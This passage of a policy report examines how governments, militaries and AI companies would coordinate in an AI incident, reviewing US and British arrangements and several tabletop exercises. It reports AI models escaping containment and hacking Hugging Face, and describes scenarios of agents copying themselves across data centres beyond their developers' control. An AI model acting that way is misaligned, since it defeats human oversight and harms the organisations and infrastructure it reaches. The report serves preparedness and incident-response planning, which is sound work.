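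It is still unclear what would trigger another order. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the June ban chaotic. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the executive order created an approval process that is voluntary in name but compulsory in practice, and cites OpenAI's agreement to limit the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Companies, hospitals and allied governments can't rehearse their part in a procedure they have never seen, though officials may have good reasons to keep details of the hacking test secret.

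The June order would make a good scenario for other countries. A facilitator in Ottawa or Berlin could tell ministers on a Friday evening that an American model used in their hospitals and tax offices will stop working at midnight. The ministers would have to find out which services depend on it, whether another model could replace it and whom to call in Washington.

### Exercises and channels between rivals

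In turn 2 of all four Robot Insurgency runs, players thought they would need China's help and wished the US and Chinese governments had set up a back channel beforehand. The real US government has since announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, after a summit between the two countries in September 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

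A channel is useful only if the people at each end know what it is for. Suppose an American official calls a Chinese counterpart to report that an AI agent has copied itself into data centres in both countries. The Chinese official has to decide whether the call is a warning, an accusation or an attempt to learn where China's data centres are weak. The American has to decide how much to reveal about a private company's model. If they first face these decisions during an emergency, they could lose hours while the agent spreads.

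Rivals could practise such calls together. In 2023, OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a research group at the University of California, held a workshop on confidence-building measures, steps that reduce the risk of rivals misunderstanding each other. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) lists joint tabletop exercises among the workshop's proposals, along with crisis hotlines and sharing information about incidents.

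The main objection is that each side would learn too much about the other. An official who explains how long it takes to isolate a data centre also tells a rival how much time an attacker would have. Both sides might therefore send people who know little, or tell their participants to act out a policy their governments would never follow. The exercise could then create false confidence, which may be more dangerous than holding no exercise.

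A joint exercise can avoid much of this by covering only the conversation between the governments. The organisers could invent a third country, a fictional company and a model that neither side owns, so that nobody has to describe real defences. Players would practise drafting the first message, showing that a warning is genuine, and asking for help without admitting fault. The exercise would not test whether either government could contain the agent, but each can rehearse that separately.

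The two governments could also start with separate exercises on the same scenario and exchange only a few answers, such as how serious each considered the incident and whether it would have called the other. China's guidelines already have four levels of severity that could be used to compare the answers. If China would treat an escaped agent as a top-level emergency and the United States would leave it to the company, both governments need to know that before their first call about a real incident.

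The simplest preparation is a live drill of the channel. An official in Washington could send a test message at an unannounced hour, and Beijing could do the same a month later. Each side would record how long the message took to reach someone with the authority to reply. The drill would reveal no secrets about AI, and it would test whether a message reaches such a person quickly, which a discussion has to take for granted.

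## How civilian and military roles would need to interact

An AI company can switch off its own model, but it can't search a stranger's computer or compel a power company to help. Civilian agencies can go to court, warn the public and prosecute. Armed forces and intelligence services can watch foreign networks, break into them and communicate without the public internet. A serious incident could need all three groups within a day. Smith and colleagues report that players in the Robot Insurgency runs recognised part of this problem. The players noted that most AI talent works in private companies, and that the government would learn what the agents were doing only if the owners of the affected networks told it.

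### The American arrangements

The main American rules for a cyber emergency are in Presidential Policy Directive 41, which the White House (2016) issued under President Obama. It splits the work on a significant incident into four parts:

- **Threat response.** The FBI, acting for the Justice Department, investigates, collects evidence and tries to stop whoever is responsible.
- **Asset response.** The Department of Homeland Security, now through CISA, helps the victim protect its systems and looks for others at risk.
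- **Intelligence support.** The Office of the Director of National Intelligence pulls together what the intelligence agencies know.
- **The victim's own response.** The organisation under attack looks after its own systems, customers and public statements.

The armed forces lead only when the incident is on their own networks. For the largest incidents, the agencies work together through a temporary Unified Coordination Group, and each agency keeps its own legal powers.

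The directive seems to remain in effect despite recent policy changes. President Trump's 2025 order on preparedness did not include it in a review of response policies, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Trump EO Aims to Streamline Critical Infrastructure Resilience*. The draft update of CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2025) is still based on it. A June 2026 memorandum rescinded two older security directives, but ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* does not list this directive as one of them.

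It fits an AI incident awkwardly because it assumes that the organisation in trouble is a victim. In the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face was a victim, but OpenAI was the source and the only company that could stop its models. A company in that position needs CISA's help while the FBI may be investigating it. Its lawyers will probably want engineers to say as little as possible when responders need them to explain how the model behaves.

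Federal powers to issue emergency directives also do not cover private companies' data centres, which hold the machines that matter most. CISA can issue these directives to civilian federal agencies. Under the June memorandum, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) can do the same for national security systems, such as those that carry classified military data.

American law limits what the armed forces can do at home. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use federal troops to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress has authorised it. Other statutes let the military lend equipment and give expert advice to civilian police, but generally do not let it take part in searches, seizures or arrests. A military specialist could therefore advise FBI agents on a compromised server, but should not search it. Civilian authorities normally have to ask for military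 help, and they stay in charge of the response.

The Insurrection Act, an exception to the Posse Comitatus Act, lets a president use troops at home in some kinds of unrest, though it is hard to see how it would apply to software. The Posse Comitatus Act also does not cover National Guard troops under a governor's command. A governor can call out the state's Guard, which in many states has cyber units, so the first uniformed specialists to reach an affected hospital might well work for the state.

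### How Britain divides the work

Britain keeps intelligence and civilian cyber defence closer together. The National Cyber Security Centre, which helps organisations recover from serious attacks, is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, so a warning from a secret source passes through fewer organisations before it reaches someone who can help a company. The National Crime Agency leads on serious cybercrime. The National Cyber Force, which operates against targets abroad, draws its staff from GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence and other bodies.

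The rules on troops look more like the American ones. Under the arrangements for military aid to the civil authorities, a civilian body asks for help, a minister normally has to approve the request, and civilians keep overall responsibility. Government guidance treats military help as a last resort, for when civilian bodies lack the means to cope.

The British model has a drawback too, because an AI company may hesitate to open its systems to an intelligence agency, especially if the company is foreign or fears that the agency will keep what it learns about the company's AI model. A British tabletop exercise should have the company's lawyer say what GCHQ staff may look at and take away.

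### Five decisions where the roles meet

The table shows who would probably make each decision in the United States. Its entries are interpretations of general rules, since none of those rules was written for an AI system acting outside its developer's control.

| Decision | Who would probably decide | Whom they would need to consult |
|---|---|---|
| Call the event an accident, a crime or an attack | The Justice Department for a crime and the president for an armed attack, but nobody in particular for an accident | The company, the victims and the intelligence agencies |
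| Isolate a data centre | The company that runs it, or a court or the president if the company refuses | CISA, and customers such as hospitals |
| Give classified information to company staff | The agency that classified it | The FBI and the company's head of security |
| Act against systems abroad | The president, or an official with delegated authority | The State Department, the FBI, the company and perhaps the country where the machines are |
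| Hand authority back | Whoever took it | The company, CISA and the victims |

Responders need to classify the incident first because accidents, crimes and foreign attacks lead to different actions. After an accident, engineers want to restore service. After a crime, investigators want the machines left as they are. If officials suspect an attack by a foreign state, they may want to keep everything secret while they prepare a response. If three organisations each classify the incident differently, one could destroy evidence by restoring service, or another could keep a hospital offline to preserve evidence for a prosecution that never happens.

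In July 2026, the US government was slow to publicly label the incident at Hugging Face. *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026) reported that the White House was monitoring the incident two days after OpenAI named its models as the source. The same day, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reported that the FBI had declined to comment. This restraint did little visible harm because OpenAI had already admitted responsibility. It would have been more dangerous if the victim had been a weapons manufacturer and nobody had come forward.

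The law is part of the difficulty. In October, lawmakers and legal experts were still debating whether to hold AI companies liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, consumer protection rules or a new law (Johnson, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, 2026). The Act mostly concerns people who access computers intentionally, and a company may not have intended its agent to do so. President Trump's June executive order told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting AI-assisted hacking, including the use of agents to access data illegally (National Law Review, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The order is better suited to criminals who use agents to hack than to cases where an agent breaks in without being told to.

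A government could avoid much of this by using a provisional label. For the first day, for example, responders would treat the event as "unexplained". They would preserve evidence, contain the model and warn victims, but not retaliate against anyone. A facilitator can test the idea by asking every player to write down, after each inject, a label and the one fact that would change it.

Isolating a data centre ought to be easier, because the company can do it without anyone's permission. If the company hesitates, the FBI would usually need a judge to approve a seizure. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close communications facilities during war or the threat of war, but it is doubtful whether that power extends to a data centre full of AI chips. The export control order of June 2026 led to two models being switched off, but its legal basis was foreigners' access to them, which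 may not be an issue in the next emergency.

The AI company and government officials each have a reason to wait for the other to act. The company would rather be ordered to cut off customers, who may sue if it does so voluntarily, while officials would rather the company volunteered because their power to order it is uncertain. The two sides could agree beforehand on the wording of a formal request, who may send it and what legal protection a company gets for complying. A tabletop exercise would quickly expose the lack of an agreement if the facilitator asked the company's lawyer whether a phone call from CISA was enough for the company to act.

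Secrecy causes a different sort of delay. Suppose the NSA learns from a source abroad that a foreign service controls three administrator accounts at an AI company. The engineer who can close the accounts probably has no security clearance. Clearances can take months to get, and foreign citizens normally can't hold one. But the engineer needs only the names of the accounts, not information about the source. If nobody has the authority to approve a three-line unclassified version at night, the warning will reach only a cleared executive who doesn't know how to use it.

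Civilian and military leaders also need information from the developer. Ministers in the European exercises depended on what the developer chose to tell them, and an American general would be in much the same position. Organisers can easily imitate both problems by giving some players sealed injects. Only people who hold a real clearance may open the classified ones, and only company players may open the ones about the model. The group then finds out how long it takes to put the two kinds of information together.

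Acting abroad is the decision most likely to start a second crisis. The Robot Insurgency players wanted a way to counterattack the rogue agents, and their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Some also asked for rules of engagement, which are instructions on when and how forces may act, because the United States had never faced an opponent of this kind. Copies of an agent might be running on a university's servers in a friendly country. That country could see an American operation to delete them as an attack, and the operation might destroy evidence the FBI was about to collect.

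Private companies may soon take part in such operations. A presidential memorandum signed on 12 August 2026 set up a programme in which vetted American firms can carry out surveillance and offensive cyber operations against foreign criminal organisations. ExecutiveGov's *Trump Signs Memo Expanding Private Cyber Ops Against TCOs* explains that two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must approve each operation in writing. They may not approve operations that are likely to kill or seriously injure people or that would count as a use of force under international law. Firms must post a bond of at least $1 million. The operating procedures must cover how to avoid clashes with the intelligence agencies, the State Department and the armed forces.

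The memorandum puts civilians in charge and has a clearer approval rule than most of the arrangements above. But it covers criminal organisations, which an AI agent that no human controls is not, and it would not obviously let an AI company pursue its own escaped model onto a foreign server. The programme also depends on identifying the right target. Nick Carr, a technical director at Microsoft's threat intelligence centre and formerly of CISA, warned that few organisations can attribute cybercrime reliably and that people are "regularly and willingly wrong" about important incidents (Coker, 2026, *President Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*). An AI agent using stolen credentials would make attribution harder.

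Few exercises get as far as handing authority back. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took 18 days to lift its order, and it attached conditions. The company knows its own systems best, but it wants its service running again and so has the strongest reason to declare them safe too soon. An agency that has taken control has reason to wait too long, because it will be blamed for a second incident and get little credit for a prompt restart. The handover also has to deal with the accounts that investigators and military specialists may have on the company's network, and any copies they may hold of its logs or even the model.

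The simplest safeguard is to have emergency powers and soldiers' passwords expire, for example after 72 hours, unless a named civilian official renews them in writing. Having a time limit matters more than its exact length, because with a limit someone has to argue for keeping control, instead of the company having to argue for getting it back.

### Which roles the exercises included

CISA's June 2024 exercise brought all three groups together but focused on sharing information. Judging by their published accounts, most other exercises have left out at least one group.

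| Exercise | Roles or participants named | Not named |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, January 2025 | Emergency services, federal agencies, private-sector partners | Armed forces, a frontier AI company |
| Institute for Security and Technology, April 2025 | CIA, State Department, China | The AI company, the armed forces |
| US Army, April 2026 | Army leaders, Cyber Command, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others | CISA, the FBI, local government |
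| Red Kraken, July 2026 | Members of Congress as Washington, an AI agent as Beijing | Port, rail and software companies |
| REAIM game | Two states, two companies, an aid organisation, insurgents, a drug cartel and cybercriminals | A domestic AI emergency for them to handle together |

The simulation closest to a real loss of control was run by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington on 8 April 2025. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes how players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI company, followed by signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure, and the possibility that China had discovered AGI. Players had to judge the intelligence, choose a proportionate response and work out how to contain the problem.

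The scenario rightly centred on the label problem, but the account names no player for the company where the model might have escaped. If nobody played the company, a CIA player who wanted to know whether the model was still running would have had to rely on the organisers. In a real crisis, the answer would come from a company engineer with a lawyer on the line, and getting it would be much of the work. One attendee, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these contingencies. He may well be right, although a symposium attendee would not necessarily know about classified plans.

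On 30 January 2025 the Center for AI Policy, a research and advocacy group, and Fairfax County, Virginia, brought together public safety leaders, federal officials and AI experts for a tabletop exercise focused on local responders. According to the Center's *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* (2025), participants discussed how AI could delay responses, shut systems down for long periods and undermine trust in first responders. The scenarios used tools that already existed or that the organisers expected within a year.

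The county exercise included the people who would take the calls if an AI incident disabled a hospital or jammed the 911 lines, whom national exercises rarely include. The organisers, who wanted more action on AI risks, called it a wake-up call but did not list what the players decided, so it is hard to tell what the county learned. In a useful follow-up, the organisers would ask a dispatcher whom to tell in Washington, then ask that person whether they would recognise the report as an AI incident.

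RAND's Societal Warfare games give another reason to invite local officials. In seven games between June 2025 and April 2026, players faced a Chinese influence campaign that exploited anger about AI and job losses and then turned into physical attacks on AI infrastructure. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports that the players struggled to tell protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage apart in time to respond. State and local officials might meet such a campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies. The fire brigade and county police would handle a fire at a data centre until someone established that a foreign state was involved, so an exercise could test who would tell them and what would change once they knew.

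The US Army's exercise had almost the opposite mix of participants. On 27 April 2026, 14 senior cybersecurity executives met Army leaders at the Pentagon for half a day. In the scenario, an adversary used AI during a crisis in the Indo-Pacific to attack Army networks continuously and faster than people could defend them. The Army wanted to find existing AI tools it could adopt and hoped to test promising ones within 30 to 90 days, according to EIN Presswire's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, which the Army's public affairs staff wrote.

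That is a legitimate aim, and the companies and the Army will at least know each other in a crisis. But it could also distort a civilian response. If an AI company's security chief has spent two afternoons at the Pentagon and none at CISA, the chief's first call may go to a general who has no authority over the incident. The Army could easily invite CISA and the FBI to the next round.

Military and civilian systems also depend on each other in ways that an exercise's list of participants may not show. On 21 July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a game about a crisis over Taiwan in 2027. Members of two House committees played the US government against Red Kraken, an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Both sides spread a limited number of tokens over ten targets, and a side won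 a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent. Five targets were traditional, such as ports and railways, and five involved AI or data, such as logistics software and sensors.

In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the attacker first disrupted West Coast ports for about three to five days. When the Americans protected the main transport hubs, the attacker kept targeting the ports but also attacked the commercial software and IT services that connect shippers with the government. In the third move, it corrupted the information that AI logistics tools use to schedule cargo. *Red Kraken* concludes that China could slow an American mobilisation without doing permanent damage, and recommends that CISA and the Pentagon map the commercial software the military relies on.

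In a game described by Defense One (2026), lawmakers had to decide how closely to coordinate with private operators and whether moving US forces would deter China or make the crisis worse. Someone from a port could have explained what the operators would do on their own initiative. The military does depend on private companies, because a general who needs ammunition moved to a port relies on companies outside military command. But one game with a simple token rule and ten targets chosen by its designers can't show what China would do.

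The REAIM game comes closest to representing each interest separately. Ivo de Nooijer and Diederik Stolk developed it for the Dutch foreign and defence ministries, for students to play at a summit on responsible military AI. *REAIM War Game* explains that the factions have different objectives, which they keep hidden from one another, and that each of the two states consists of four teams that have to agree on a strategy. States and companies can research new AI capabilities and trade access to them, so a government that wants a company's AI may have to bargain for it.

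Each turn has a planning phase and an execution phase. A team announces an action, everyone argues about whether it would work, and the facilitator sets the chance of success in steps of 10% before the team rolls a ten-sided die. Teams submit cyber operations in writing instead, and the facilitators usually carry them out without revealing who ordered them, so players may not know who attacked them.

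The game is weak as a rehearsal for an AI incident because each turn covers six to 12 months and its purpose is to teach players what AI can do in war. But its structure would be easy to adapt. Designers could cut the turn to an hour, make one of the companies the source of the attack, and give that company a hidden objective of avoiding a lawsuit. They could also split the state into a police team, a cyber defence team, a military team and a cabinet. Organisers could then observe how long the company takes to admit that the agent is its own.

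RAND's runs of its Robot Insurgency exercise show that organisers can miss important agencies even when they try to invite a broad range of participants. Several military officials took part. Smith and colleagues list invitees from the departments of War (the administration's name for Defense), State, Treasury and Commerce, and from the intelligence community. They do not list Homeland Security or Justice, the two departments that lead the domestic response under Directive 41. Some former officials may have worked at those departments, and the FBI, which is part of Justice, also belongs partly to the intelligence community. Still, the omission may help explain why players knew so little about which infrastructure to unplug.

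### How early to involve the armed forces

Speed is the main argument for calling in the military early. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who commands the Army's cyber forces, said at the April exercise that "speed wins, scale decides". Armed forces have staff on duty at all hours, and their secure lines could keep working if agents compromised the ordinary phone network. Military and intelligence units may also be the only ones already watching the foreign server an attack comes from. If civilian officials wait until they are sure they need this help, a fast-moving agent may have spread well beyond the first data centre.

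The current administration leans towards using such capabilities. Its March 2026 cyber strategy calls for the full range of defensive and offensive operations to disrupt hostile networks (Smith, 2026, *Trump Cyber Strategy Outlines Offensive Posture, Federal Network Security Push*). In RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, the players who expected a lasting advantage from reaching AGI first leaned the same way, and some of their options would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. This makes it risky to involve the armed forces from the first hour, because advisers already inclined to act would have the means close at hand and perhaps only a provisional idea of who was responsible.

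In another set of exercises, about cyberattacks, players facing possible Chinese or Russian attacks held back from quick retaliation because they were unsure who was responsible, according to The Republic of Agora (2025). One said the group had to "hurry up and wait", stalling for time while also taking forceful action. Because a rival government can't see that hesitation, only American cyber units going on alert, it may prepare for an attack that nobody in Washington has decided to launch.

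Secrecy is the more practical objection. Once an incident moves into military channels, officials tend to classify what they know, and the engineers who understand the model may stop receiving the information they need. Warnings may reach victims later. Journalists, courts and legislators will find it harder to establish afterwards whether the response was lawful, which matters a good deal when the machines belong to a private company in the military's own country.

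Separating military support from military operations would resolve much of this dispute. The military can provide intelligence, secure communications and technical advice from the start under a civilian lead, since these are useful whatever the cause and don't commit anyone to a fight. Operations against foreign systems need a separate decision by someone who has heard the evidence for both an accident and an attack. The line between support and operations is not always clear, because spying on a foreign server can look much like preparing to attack it. Organisers could test the division by running one scenario twice, with military players present from the start in one version and available only on request in the other, and comparing how soon each group proposes to act abroad.

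Joint exercises carry a small risk that someone will mistake the scenario for a real event. On 9 November 1979 someone mistakenly transmitted a recorded missile-attack scenario beyond the headquarters of North American air defence, and American aircraft took off in response. Checks exposed the mistake in less than six minutes, according to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*. The article imagines a modern version in which one AI assistant summarises an invented strike, a second puts the summary in a briefing and a third recommends an urgent response, with the word "exercise" lost along the way. It recommends keeping records that show where each report came from and using exercise passwords that expire. A company and an army rehearsing together should also keep their injects off any system that can give a real order.
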